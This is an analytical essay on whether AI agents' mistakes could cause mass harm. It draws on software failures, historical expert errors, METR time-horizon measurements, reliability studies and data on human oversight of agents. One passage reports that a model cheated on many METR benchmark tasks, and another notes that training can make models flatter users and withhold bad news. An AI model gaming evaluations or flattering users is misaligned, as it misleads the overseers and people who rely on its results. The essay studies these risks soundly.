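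However, there have been many more than 50 chances for something to go badly wrong. If 10,000 important installations had each run independently for 50 years without a mass catastrophe, that would be 500,000 trials, and the upper bound would fall to 6 in a million per installation per year. If people then put AI in charge of 100 new installations that were no more dangerous than the old ones, the added risk would be at most 0.06% a year. But this doesn't improve the bound for the whole world, because 10,000 installations at 6 in a million each still add up to 6% a year.

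The many smaller failures are also evidence about the risk of catastrophe. For example, if there had been 1,000 serious software failures (an invented number) and none had grown into a mass catastrophe, the chance of the next one doing so would probably be below 0.3%. A long history of contained failures is evidence that something usually contains them, perhaps good engineering, quick human intervention, or the limited reach of each system. This evidence applies to AI only if AI failures resemble past ones and are about as independent of each other.

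### Is the largest loss so far a ceiling?

The worst case on record is a poor guide to the maximum when losses are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large values are rare but much more common than the ordinary run of cases would suggest. Knight, for example, lost $7.5 million in 2011 and about 60 times as much the following year. The record is a better guide for quantities like human height, where the tallest person in a large crowd is not much taller than the next tallest.

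In a simple heavy-tailed model, the chance that a loss is at least k times as large as some level, given that it exceeds that level, is

P(X > kx | X > x) = k^(−α)

where a smaller α means a heavier tail. If α is 1, one in ten record-breaking losses is at least ten times the old record. If α is 0.5, nearly one in three is.

Under the same model, few accidents deadlier than the 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people, would kill a million. The proportion would be about one in 2,900 if α is 1 and about one in 54 if α is 0.5. It depends heavily on α, and eight hand-picked cases are far too few to estimate α.

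The model also leaves out physical limits. A crashing airliner can kill the people on board and perhaps some on the ground, but it can't kill a million people, no matter how badly its software fails. The Therac-25 could only harm the patient on the table. The equipment that the software controlled was the main limit on the damage in these cases, so the limit for an AI system depends on what people connect to it.

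### Does the record apply to AI?

Past software usually did one kind of job, so the equipment attached to it limited the harm it could cause. Horizon, for example, kept accounts and could not have given a patient an overdose. Customers can use the same AI model for accounting, medicine and programming, which makes that limit much less definite.

AI agents also have more discretion. Knight's program repeated a single action, and a cap on orders would have stopped it. An agent that chooses its own steps can go wrong in ways that nobody thought to guard against. But discretion could sometimes prevent an accident. An agent with a general understanding of trading might have noticed that 4 million trades made no sense for 212 customer orders.

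Finally, AI models are much harder to inspect than conventional software. The Ariane inquiry started work on 13 June 1996, and by the time it reported on 19 July it had identified the faulty conversion and reproduced the failure by simulation. An AI model's behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers, and engineers usually can't identify which ones caused an error, or be sure that retraining has removed the error without creating another. But readable code doesn't guarantee a quick correction. Fujitsu's engineers could read Horizon's code and some knew about its faults, yet the Post Office kept relying on its data for years.

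## How large have the errors of well-meaning experts and planners been?

Software failures have mostly harmed people through the equipment the software controlled. Doctors, aid agencies and governments can harm many more people by mistake, because whole populations follow their advice or live under their plans. Their record is therefore a harder test of DeepMind's claim that ordinary safety practices have made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely. Three public health errors and one famine show how far a mistaken belief can spread and how long it can take to correct.

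### Laying babies on their front

From the mid-1950s, many childcare books told parents to put babies to sleep on their fronts. Benjamin Spock's bestseller *Baby and Child Care* recommended the back in its 1955 edition and the front a year later. Spock later explained that a baby on its back was more likely to choke on vomit and might get a flattened head. Nobody had tested this reasoning, though it sounded sensible.

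Babies who sleep on their front are much more likely to die of sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS), the unexplained death of an apparently healthy infant. Gilbert, Salanti and colleagues (2005), in *Infant sleeping position and the sudden infant death syndrome*, compared 83 childcare texts with the medical evidence of the time. They combined the results of 40 studies of sleeping position in order of publication to see when the danger first became statistically detectable. It was detectable from the first two studies, both published by 1970. In those studies combined, the odds of SIDS were 2.93 times as high for babies on their front as for babies on their back. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 1.15 to 7.47, but it excluded 1, which would mean no difference. Books still recommended the front until 1988, and they did not consistently recommend the back until 1995.

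An even earlier warning came in 1944, when a pathologist in New York State noticed that two thirds of babies who had apparently suffocated were lying face down. A short campaign against front sleeping followed. A paediatrician then covered babies' faces with blankets, found that they still got enough oxygen, and rejected the warning. He also complained that it made parents feel guilty.

After 1970, nobody combined the two studies, and one study's author doubted his own result. Another researcher reported that 85% of SIDS victims in a large American study lay on their fronts, but claimed without control data that this was normal. No study of the question appeared between 1970 and 1986, although several teams were collecting data.

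The advice also made its own harm harder to detect. Suppose front sleeping triples a baby's risk of death, and babies in poor families start with three times the risk of those in rich ones. If only the rich families follow the advice, babies in both groups die at the same rate, and a simple comparison shows no danger. Gilbert and colleagues call this the "healthy adopter" effect. They found an odds ratio for front sleeping of 2.95 in studies from before the advice changed and 6.91 in later ones, though biased reporting by parents may explain part of the difference.

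SIDS rates fell by 50–70% in many countries once parents heard that they should not put babies to sleep on their fronts. Gilbert and colleagues estimate that the earlier advice to use that position caused 11,000 deaths in England and Wales between 1974 and 1991, and at least 50,000 in the United States, the rest of Europe and Australasia. They call the first figure crude, because it assumes that without the advice the SIDS rate would have been as low as it was after the 1991 safety campaign. But even half the combined total would be almost 90 times the death toll of the 737 MAX crashes.

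The evidence doctors had in 1970, two studies with a wide margin of error, might not have justified reversing the advice. The comparison of front sleeping with all other positions did not become statistically significant until 1986. But Gilbert and colleagues argue that the early result should at least have prompted more research.

### Egypt's injection campaigns

Schistosomiasis, a disease caused by parasitic worms, was once Egypt's most important public health problem. From the 1950s to the early 1980s, the health ministry treated it with mass injections of tartar emetic, on the advice of the World Health Organization (WHO). Elgharably, Gomaa and colleagues (2016), in *Hepatitis C in Egypt*, put the total at 36 million injections over 18 years. Each patient typically needed six to nine. Health workers reused their equipment and, according to *Prevalence and Modes of Transmission of Hepatitis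 C Virus Infection*, often boiled it for less than two minutes.

This spread hepatitis C, a virus that can destroy the liver. Science News' *Treating one disease caused another* reports that the authorities had considered their disinfection sufficient by the standards of the time. They could not have tested for the virus, because scientists identified it only in 1989. About 80% of infections cause no early symptoms, and liver disease may take 20 to 30 years to appear. The injections stopped before anyone had discovered the harm, because a better oral drug had become available.

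Frank, Mohamed and colleagues (2000), in *The role of parenteral antischistosomal therapy in the spread of hepatitis C virus in Egypt*, examined data on 8,499 Egyptians from four regions. Age groups with more exposure to schistosomiasis injections had more hepatitis C. Infection was also less common among younger people, and the timing of the drop depended on when each region had switched to an oral drug. They concluded that the injection campaigns might have caused the world's largest spread of blood-borne disease through medical treatment.

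Later work suggests that the campaigns caused a much smaller share of the infections. In *Characterizing the historical role of parenteral antischistosomal therapy in hepatitis C virus transmission in Egypt*, Ayoub, Chemaitelly and colleagues (2020) use a mathematical model to estimate that 16.4 million people caught the virus between 1950 and 2018, and that the campaigns directly infected about 964,000 of them, or 6%. They suspect the main cause was the rapid growth of health care with poor infection control. *Female Genital Cutting and Hepatitis C Spread in Egypt* points out that other countries ran similar campaigns without a comparable epidemic.

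The 6% leaves out onward infections. If a patient caught the virus from a campaign injection and a dentist's unsterilised tools later passed it to someone else, the model attributes the second infection to dental care. The campaigns' full share is therefore probably higher, though it is unclear by how much. The rest of the epidemic also came largely from people trying to treat patients, so it too resulted from well-meaning errors, though less centralised ones.

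*Hepatitis C Elimination in Egypt* attributes 7.6% of the country's deaths before mass treatment with modern drugs to the virus. Egypt has roughly half a million deaths a year, so that would be nearly 40,000 annually. Over two or three decades the epidemic could have killed close to a million people, though the campaigns caused only some of those deaths. Doctors were slow to discuss it in public, and Egyptian liver specialists told Salon (2003) that they feared losing their jobs if they spoke out.

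### Arsenic in Bangladesh's wells

Many young children in Bangladesh used to die of infections from surface water. In the 1970s UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, worked with the government to install tube wells, narrow pipes with hand pumps that draw water from underground. The well water contained far fewer germs, but in many places it also contained natural arsenic, which slowly causes skin disease and cancer. *Contamination of drinking-water by arsenic in Bangladesh* (Smith, Lingas and Rahman, 2000) calls this the largest poisoning of a population in history.

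Standard water tests did not cover arsenic at the time, so nobody checked the wells for it. Skin lesions typically appear after about ten years of exposure, and cancers after more than 20. A dermatologist in Calcutta identified the first cases in 1983 in patients from West Bengal, an Indian state that borders Bangladesh, and by 1987 he and his colleagues had seen several patients from Bangladesh. Scientists did not confirm arsenic in Bangladeshi wells until 1993, by which time private companies had installed millions more wells. In 1997 UNICEF reported that it had beaten its target for access to "safe" water, counting tube wells towards the total.

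A British survey in 1998 found that 35% of 2,022 samples exceeded the national limit of 50 micrograms per litre, and estimated that about 21 million people were drinking water above that limit. The response was slow even after experts understood the problem. Three years after Smith first advised the WHO on it, emergency teams had reached only a few hundred villages.

The death toll is uncertain. Smith and colleagues cite an estimate that drinking a litre a day of water at the national arsenic limit could eventually kill as many as 13 in every 1,000 people through cancer. For 21 million people, that would be about 270,000 deaths. The true number could be higher because many wells far exceeded the limit, or lower because people can switch to a clean well. Food Safety News' *Millions chronically exposed to arsenic in drinking water* (2010) describes a ten-year study of 12,000 people that linked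 more than 20% of deaths in one district to arsenic. The article applies that share to the whole country, which a study of one district can't justify. The wells also protected people from infections, so their net effect on deaths is less clear than the number of poisonings suggests.

### The Great Leap Forward

In 1958 China's leader, Mao Zedong, launched the Great Leap Forward, an attempt to industrialise the country rapidly. The government merged farms into huge communes, replaced family kitchens with communal dining halls, and sent millions of villagers to build dams and make steel. It also promoted new farming methods, such as planting crops very close together and ploughing a metre deep, falsely believing they would raise yields enormously.

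Local officials competed to promise record harvests. One year the government reported 375 million tons of grain when farms had produced only about 200 million, according to EBSCO. Mao used such promises to demand more grain from the countryside. When he visited one county in August 1958, he believed the wildly exaggerated figures and asked what people would do with the extra food.

The political scientist James Scott, reviewing several histories of the famine in the London Review of Books (2012), puts the death toll at between 30 and 45 million. Scholars' estimates range from 15 to 50 million. *Advancing a milder version of Mao's calamities*, in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, reports that a Chinese mathematician published in an influential party-run newspaper claims at most 2.5 million deaths, which would still be a mass catastrophe.

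Senior officials had a chance to stop the policy at a party conference in the summer of 1959, where most delegates wanted to continue a retreat from it that had already begun. When the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, politely raised their concerns, Mao denounced him as a traitor to the party. Other leaders who had agreed with Peng quickly changed sides, and the party purged persistent critics down to the village level. According to Scott, most of the famine's victims died about half a year later, between January and April 1960. Mao received a frank report on mass starvation in October 1960, and by early 1961 the government had abandoned the policy and was importing grain.

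Scott had already proposed a general explanation for disasters of this kind. *Authoritarian High Modernism*, a chapter of his book *Seeing Like a State* (1998), attributes them to a combination of four conditions: the state first simplifies society so that officials can measure and rearrange it, planners with great confidence in science then try to redesign people's lives, the state has the power to impose the design, and civil society is too weak to resist. Scott's main examples were Soviet collective farming, forced resettlement in Tanzania and the planned city of Brasília. Understanding Society's *High modernism and expert knowledge* (2010) adds the Great Leap Forward. In a passage that Isegoria's *High Modernism* (2014) quotes, Scott calls the simplifications "unremarkable tools of modern statecraft", because governments also need them to provide welfare.

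### What made these errors so large?

| Case | Source of authority | Why people missed or ignored the harm | Suppressed reports | How long correction took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infant sleep | Doctors and childcare authors | The deaths looked unexplained, and families who took the advice had a lower risk to begin with | None known, but researchers left data unpublished | About 20 years after the first sufficient evidence |
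| Hepatitis C | Health ministry, advised by the WHO | Unknown virus and decades without symptoms | Some doctors were afraid to speak | The injections ended before anyone found the harm |
| Arsenic | UNICEF and the government, then private sellers | Clear water, no arsenic tests and a delay of ten years or more | None known | Ten years from the first cases to confirmation in Bangladesh; unfinished in 2000 |
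| Great Leap Forward | Communist Party | Villagers could see it, but officials sent false figures upwards | Purges of critics | About three years |

Each of the four errors reached a very large number of people through a single piece of advice, treatment or plan. In the public health cases, the added risk to each person was often small. Advice that raised the risk of death by 1 in 1,000 for 100 million people would kill 100,000 of them, but most doctors would see too few cases to notice a pattern.

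Some large errors happened without coercion. No government forced parents to lay their babies on their fronts, and by 2000 about three quarters of Bangladesh's tube wells were privately owned. But the one case that met all of Scott's conditions was by far the deadliest, even though it ended soonest. The people who were starving could plainly see the harm, so better detection alone would not have saved them.

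### Was the famine an honest mistake?

The Great Leap Forward is a poor example of an honest mistake. Militiamen blocked starving people from leaving for the cities. ChinaFile's *Who Killed More* notes that party officials beat people to death for trying to escape or on suspicion of hoarding grain. Scott argues that Mao did not intend the deaths, but finds it inconceivable that he was unaware of the policy's massive problems by the 1959 conference.

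Harm counts as a mistake here only if whoever causes it does not know it will follow. The first months of the campaign may qualify, since many officials and even some peasants believed in it and the figures misled planners. The period after the conference is much harder to describe this way, because by then the government had punished the people who warned it. Most of the famine's deaths came in that later period and so do not count as honest error.

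The precedents other than the famine are much smaller. The infant-sleep advice killed tens of thousands of people, and the arsenic may eventually kill hundreds of thousands. The largest may come close to a mass catastrophe, but none clearly caused more than a million deaths through honest error alone. These cases are also failures hand-picked from a field that has run a huge number of successful programmes.

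This partly supports DeepMind's claim, which concerns harm on the scale of humanity. But the explanation that safety engineering keeps human mistakes small doesn't fit these cases well. Safety engineers usually look for a part that fails or a reading outside its normal range. The pumps and syringes worked as expected, and nobody was measuring what went wrong.

DeepMind puts slow harm in a separate category because people in principle have time to counteract it. The cases also raise a problem with that category. Parents and doctors had about two decades to correct the infant-sleep advice after the evidence was available, but did not do so because they did not know it was wrong. The case does not look structural in the other sense either, since changing the advice was enough to prevent many of the deaths.

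The famine is still relevant to AI in a narrower way, because it shows how an honest error can start a process that people then continue for dishonest reasons, as also happened with Horizon. If an AI system mistakenly overestimated a harvest and a government seized grain based on that forecast, officials might defend the forecast long after villagers began to starve.

### Could AI advisers repeat errors like these?

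An AI system could probably have caught the infant-sleep error much earlier. Combining two published studies is easy, and software could repeat the calculation whenever a new study appeared. Combining studies would have helped less with hepatitis C, since no article described the virus until 1989. In Bangladesh, a system with broad medical knowledge might have suggested testing for arsenic, but somebody would still have had to take the samples.

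AI systems may also absorb the errors of the experts they learn from. A language model trained on the childcare books of the 1970s would have been given many recommendations to put babies to sleep on their fronts, with plausible reasons. If its developers had then checked its advice by comparing families who followed it with families who did not, the healthy adopter effect would have misled them too.

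Fear is a clearer difference between human and AI advisers. Mao complained that his officials would not tell him the truth, although he had purged the ones who did. An AI adviser has no career to protect and could report the same harvest figure to everyone. But training can make a model flatter its users, so it could also withhold bad news. An honest adviser would also need reliable data. If every county reported a false harvest, the system would have to compare the reports with something local officials couldn't alter, such as satellite images of the fields.

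Human disagreement limited the harm in some of these cases. Childcare authors never fully agreed that babies should sleep on their fronts, and one warned in 1966 that the risk of suffocation was too great to justify what he called an American fashion. During the famine, some villages in Anhui province kept deaths down while others almost died out. If most people consulted the same AI model, fewer might dissent, and fewer might do things differently and so provide a comparison.

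For an AI system to repeat an error on the scale of the public health cases, several things would have to be true:

- Very many people act on its advice, or a government or company applies the advice to them.
- Few of them check it against an independent source.
- The harm takes years to appear, or looks like ordinary illness or bad luck.
- Nobody compares the outcomes with those of similar people who did something else, or the people who do are ignored.

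An error as large as the Great Leap Forward would probably also require leaders who continue after the harm becomes obvious, and control over something everyone depends on, such as food.

Health advice could meet the first three conditions without any unusual failure of the technology. The fourth is the easiest to prevent. Where two recommendations seem equally good, for example, a health service could assign them to patients at random and track the results for years. Random assignment removes the healthy adopter effect, because it no longer matters which families choose to follow the advice. The trial would still miss a harm that nobody thought to measure, as the first well-diggers in Bangladesh missed arsenic.

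## Is authority being handed to AI faster than its reliability improves?

An AI adviser could make an error on the scale of Egypt's injection campaigns only if people gave it comparable authority. The optimistic case assumes that they won't give AI systems that authority until the systems are reliable enough. Testing that assumption would require comparing how fast the systems become reliable with how fast people hand them consequential decisions. Researchers have begun to measure both, but mostly in software development and in units that are hard to compare.

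### What time horizons measure

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's time horizon, the best-known measure of what AI agents can do. METR estimates how long skilled people need for each of a set of software tasks, has AI agents attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve that relates an agent's chance of success to the human time. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts that the agent will succeed half the time, and the 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it predicts 80% success.

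METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures how difficult a task is, and that agents typically finish several times faster than people. A 12-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that an agent works alone for 12 hours.

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which lists the values in METR's data file as of October 2026, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached about 17 hours at 50% and 3 hours at 80%. But METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable, because only 5 of its 228 tasks take people that long. Even the 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 61 hours.

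METR has no robust estimate of the 50% time horizon for some newer models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on so many tasks that its estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if METR counted it as success.

The tasks are also easier to define and score than most real work. METR's human testers had about as little background knowledge of each task as a new employee would, and agents do worse on messier problems. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), people had completed only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more under timed conditions, and the times for the other 26 were estimates. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work, so a 12-hour horizon in programming is weak evidence of how well AI would run a hospital ward.

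Within software, though, the 80% horizon has grown quickly. In early 2025 the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of about an hour and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. By the spring of 2026 the longest 50% horizon was about 18 times as long and the longest 80% horizon about 12 times as long, although METR had changed its tasks since. This counts against the idea that agents are becoming more capable without becoming more dependable.

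### From 80% to 99%

An 80% success rate is far too low for an agent that controls something dangerous. Aviation regulators in the United States aim for no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. METR doesn't report even a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

The Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple way to estimate it. Suppose an agent has the same chance, q, of getting through each minute of a task, measured in human working time, and that a single failure ruins the task. Its chance of completing a task of t minutes is then q^t. The 50% horizon, h, is the length at which this chance is one half, so q^h = 1/2 and q = 2^(−1/h). Substituting this value of q gives

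P(success) = 2^(−t/h)

Doubling the length of a task therefore squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

The longest task that an agent can complete with probability p is h × log₂(1/p), where h is the length of task it completes 50% of the time. If h is 12 hours, or 720 minutes, the longest task it can complete with 99% probability is 720 × 0.0145, or about 10 minutes. At 99.9%, the limit is about one minute.

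METR's 80% horizons provide a check on the formula. METR's original test of Claude Opus 4.5 gave a 50% horizon of 289 minutes, from which the formula predicts 93 minutes at 80%. The actual figure was 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. METR has since expanded its tasks and corrected an error in its calculations, which narrowed the gap for this model. The formula is still too optimistic for all six recent models that Metavert lists:

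| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon under a constant failure rate | METR's 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 95 minutes | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 114 minutes | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 232 minutes | 70 minutes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 124 minutes | 90 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 110 minutes | 54 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | 17.4 hours | 336 minutes | 186 minutes |

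For most of these models taken alone, the error is within the uncertainty of METR's estimate. Opus 4.5's 80% horizon, for example, could be from 21 to 105 minutes. All six errors are in the same direction, but they are not independent because the models attempted largely the same tasks.

Ord himself gave up the constant rate in February 2026, after Hamilton (2026) reanalysed METR's data with a formula that lets the failure rate change during a task:

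P(success) = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

If k is 1, this is Ord's original formula. If k is below 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on, so agents do worse on short tasks and better on very long ones than Ord had predicted. Hamilton found k below 1 for every model. Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* describes k = 0.6 as typical of AI agents. At that value, an agent with a 50% success rate on 12-hour tasks would reach 99% only on tasks of 37 seconds or less.

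METR's curve fits the data about as well as Hamilton's. Ord notes that METR's gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long, and he calls the 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

It isn't even clear that the failure rate falls during a task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) points out that an agent could fail at a constant rate within each task but at a higher rate on some tasks than on others. The long tasks it completed would then be mostly the easier ones, so its results would look the same as those of an agent that becomes less likely to fail as it works. Repeated attempts at the same task can help distinguish these two explanations. Zhao's analysis of such attempts suggests that the failure rate may rise during a task, but only under assumptions that METR's data can't verify.

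If horizons double every 129 days, as a recent estimate suggests, the constant-rate formula implies that agents become 99% reliable at tasks of a given length about two years after they become 50% reliable. With k = 0.6, the delay is about three and a half years. An organisation that gives an agent authority as soon as it can do the work may therefore do so years before the agent is 99% reliable.

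### How consistent are agents?

An agent with a 50% success rate can be much more reliable on some tasks than on others. When METR tested GPT-5 on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An operator who knew only the average success rate could not safely delegate even the tasks the agent always completes, because they would not know which ones those were.

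*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, whose team includes Narayanan and Kapoor, measured such differences directly. The researchers divided reliability into four dimensions:

- Consistency is whether an agent gets the same result in the same way when it repeats a task.
- Robustness is whether it still succeeds when someone rewords the instructions or one of its tools fails.
- Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches its actual success.
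- Safety is whether it obeys rules, and how much harm it does when it breaks them.

Researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents attempted 165 general assistant tasks, such as finding information on the web, and 26 airline customer-service tasks, five times each. The researchers also reworded instructions and made tools fail.

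Reliability improved only slightly overall, and less than accuracy did. Most of the gain was in customer service, with hardly any on the general tasks. Consistency improved little, and larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they have more ways to solve a problem. Most agents handled tool failures well, but many did worse when the researchers merely rephrased a request. The newest models broke rules much less often. Their most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount, which would cost a real airline or its customers money.

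However, the overall score doesn't measure how often agents fail. For each task, the researchers scored consistency as (2p − 1)², where p is the agent's success rate. An agent that always fails gets a perfect score of 1, while one that succeeds 90% of the time gets 0.64. So this measure of reliability can stay flat even as errors become much rarer. The overall score also leaves out safety, because the researchers thought an average could hide rare but severe violations.

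The study is therefore compatible with METR's figures. Agents now complete much longer tasks at a given success rate, but users still have trouble predicting when the agents will fail.

### Are the errors random or systematic?

A systematic error recurs wherever an agent meets the same situation, so it has more potential to harm many people at once than a random error, which might affect one hospital today and a different one next month. But systematic errors are usually easier to find by testing.

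Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to separate the two. They gave each model the same question at least 30 times in most experiments and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the consistent part of the error, and variance is the part that changes between attempts. A model that always chooses the same wrong answer has only bias, while for a model that chooses a different answer each time, most of the error is variance. The paper calculates what fraction of the total error was variance.

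Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of models on tasks that included science questions and software repairs. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more random their errors became. Errors were also more random in longer attempts at the same question, even though accuracy was similar, so the pattern wasn't only due to hard questions taking longer.

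Model size had a less consistent effect. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Their errors were more systematic than those of smaller models on easy questions, but tended to be more random on the hardest questions, though this last trend was noisy.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like determined pursuit of a wrong goal. If so, more of the attention that researchers now give to misalignment should go to mistakes. But the team measured only the share of error that is random, which can rise even as total error falls. They also used tasks with clear goals, and they worry that systematic errors could dominate when developers train a model on a badly specified goal. All the models they tested date from 2025 or earlier.

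Random errors are easier to reduce than bias because they tend to cancel out. Averaging ten answers to the same question cut the variance to about a tenth but left the bias unchanged. A flood forecaster could use this method, but an agent that has already opened a dam's gates can't repeat the action and average the results. Its operator could pay more to have several copies vote before each irreversible step, but the vote would not catch an error that all the copies share.

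### How much do people delegate?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides the most detailed evidence on delegation. It studied Claude Code, the company's programming agent, and nearly a million actions by agents that Anthropic's customers built.

People usually let Claude Code work alone only briefly, for a median of about 45 seconds at a time. But the longest stretches, at the 99.9th percentile, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, before falling back somewhat. The growth was steady, with no jumps when Anthropic released new models, which suggests that people were delegating more for reasons other than better models. Growing trust, product improvements and more ambitious projects may all have contributed.

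Experienced users also supervised the agent differently. New users let it run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving actions in advance to watching and intervening, but acknowledges that experienced users may instead be giving the agent harder tasks that need more help.

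Of the actions taken by customers' agents, 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% seemed to involve a person in some way. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. These figures are reassuring, but they describe single actions. If each action independently had a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, an agent that took 100 actions would have a 55% chance of taking at least one irreversible action.

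Anthropic also found some human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. The true figures are probably lower, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes marked a human as involved when none was.

Anthropic concludes that people give its models less autonomy than the models can handle. It notes that Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of nearly five hours, far longer than even the longest stretches of work, but cautions that the two aren't directly comparable. The comparison also depends on the success rate the work requires. The same model's 80% horizon is only 49 minutes, and its 99% horizon may be a few minutes or much less. A programmer who tests the result can safely accept a much higher failure rate than a nurse who gives a patient the dose an agent recommends.

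Anthropic later reported that the share of projects on the code-sharing site GitHub with signs of coding agents had more than doubled since late 2025. This shows how widely people use agents, but not how much authority they give them.

### High-stakes work

Software engineering made up nearly half of the actions in Anthropic's sample, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. Some agents retrieved patients' medical records, traded cryptocurrency or handled reactive chemicals in laboratories. Anthropic couldn't tell how many of these actions were real, and thinks many of the riskiest were tests. So the study gives little evidence that agents had taken over dangerous work on a large scale by early 2026, but it covers only one company's customers.

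Official records could fill part of the gap. The US Food and Drug Administration lists the AI-enabled medical devices it has authorised, and US federal agencies publish inventories of how they use AI. But a count of systems doesn't show how much depends on each one. For example, a hospital may have ten AI tools that doctors routinely ignore and one whose recommendations they almost always follow.

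### Do people wait for AI to earn their trust?

Anthropic's own programmers provide some evidence that people supervise an AI agent less as it improves. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their most difficult tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

But programmers can often see quickly whether a program works. In medicine, law or finance, checking an agent's answer may take as much expertise as producing it. Anthropic suggests that trust may therefore grow more slowly in those fields. Trust could also grow too fast, since people who can't recognise an agent's errors may conclude that it is reliable. Similarly, parents who followed advice to put their babies to sleep on their fronts had no obvious reason to distrust it, because nearly all of the babies survived.

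Even careful users learn little about rare failures from their own experience. By the rule of three, someone who has seen 750 sessions without a serious error can be 95% confident only that such errors occur in fewer than about 1 in 250 sessions. An error rate of 1 in 250 may be good enough for writing software, but it would be far too high for a system that controls a chemical plant.

Competition puts companies that wait for more reliable AI at a disadvantage. If serious errors are rare, a company that saves money by not checking an AI agent's work may operate for years before it has one. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that unsafe car companies lost out to safer ones, but this argument is strongest where accidents are frequent enough for customers and regulators to notice which companies are safer.

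Liability has a similar weakness. The prospect of a lawsuit gives a company good reason to prevent errors it could afford to pay for. But a company worth $1 billion that causes $100 billion of damage can pay at most 1% of the cost, so its owners have little financial reason to care about the rest. Liability also depends on someone tracing the harm to the company, which took decades for some of the public health errors. Regulators and insurers can partly make up for these weaknesses by requiring safeguards in advance. Armed forces face much weaker pressure from customers and courts, so neither argument offers much reassurance about military AI.

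### What evidence would settle the question?

No single dataset compares the reliability of AI systems with the stakes of the decisions people give them. Evidence from programming suggests that people have so far been fairly cautious about giving AI more authority there, but it can't show whether the same is true in hospitals, power grids or governments.

A useful series would follow particular kinds of work, such as prescribing drugs or controlling a power grid, over several years. For each one, it would record:

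- how many decisions AI systems make without a person's prior approval
- how much harm the worst plausible error could do, and whether anyone could undo it
- how often the systems make serious errors in actual use, including errors that people catch
- how many decisions the error rate is based on, so that readers can tell whether it rules out rare failures.

AI systems can make more serious errors even while their developers truthfully report that they are becoming more reliable, because the number of errors depends on the number of decisions as much as on the error rate. If AI systems made five times as many irreversible decisions without approval as a year earlier, and their rate of serious error had halved, they would make 2.5 times as many serious errors.

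## Are the mistakes of AI agents caught and undone in time?

An AI agent's error does lasting harm only if it gets past several checks. Someone may reject the action before the agent takes it, notice the error afterwards, stop the damage from spreading, or reverse it. The optimistic case assumes that these checks will keep working as agents act faster and more often. In the best-known incidents so far, people mostly noticed the error quickly and recovered what they had lost, though in two cases the victims did not know at first that they could recover it.

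### From error to lasting harm

Suppose a hospital's AI agent updates the drug records and enters one drug at a tenth of its true strength, so that nurses would give ten times the right dose. People can limit the harm at four points:

- Review happens before the action. A pharmacist who has to approve changes to the records may reject this one.
- Detection happens after it. A nurse may notice that the dose looks far too large.
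- Containment keeps the harm from growing. The hospital can block the faulty record and stop the agent from making further changes.
- Reversal restores the earlier state. The hospital can correct the record, but it can't take back doses that patients have already received.

Review can prevent the harm altogether, but it also slows down every harmless action. The later checks cost less, and their value depends on speed. If an error does harm at a steady rate, the total is

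harm = rate × (detection delay + time to contain)

For example, an agent that sends 50 wrong payments an hour will send 150 if people take two hours to notice and another hour to stop it.

The psychologist James Reason compared such defences to slices of Swiss cheese. The holes in each slice represent its weaknesses, and they keep changing in size and position. An accident happens when holes in all the slices briefly line up. Reason's model includes both active failures, such as a wrong command, and latent failures, such as two drugs in similar packaging on the same shelf. Latent failures can go unnoticed for months before they contribute to an accident.

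Several mediocre checks can be better than one good one. Three checks that each miss one error in ten let through one in 1,000 if they fail independently. But if 1% of errors come from a false belief that makes all three checks fail, about 1.1% of errors get through, 11 times as many.

The number of lasting harms also depends on how much the agents do:

lasting harms = actions × P(harmful) × P(missed | harmful) × P(irreversible | missed)

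In an invented case, agents perform 10 million actions a day, and 0.1% of these, or 10,000, are harmful. If people or safeguards catch 99% of the harmful actions, 100 remain, and if 1% of those are irreversible, the agents do lasting harm once a day. If the volume then grows a hundredfold and hurried reviewers catch only 90%, the agents take a million harmful actions a day, of which 100,000 are missed and 1,000 do lasting harm.

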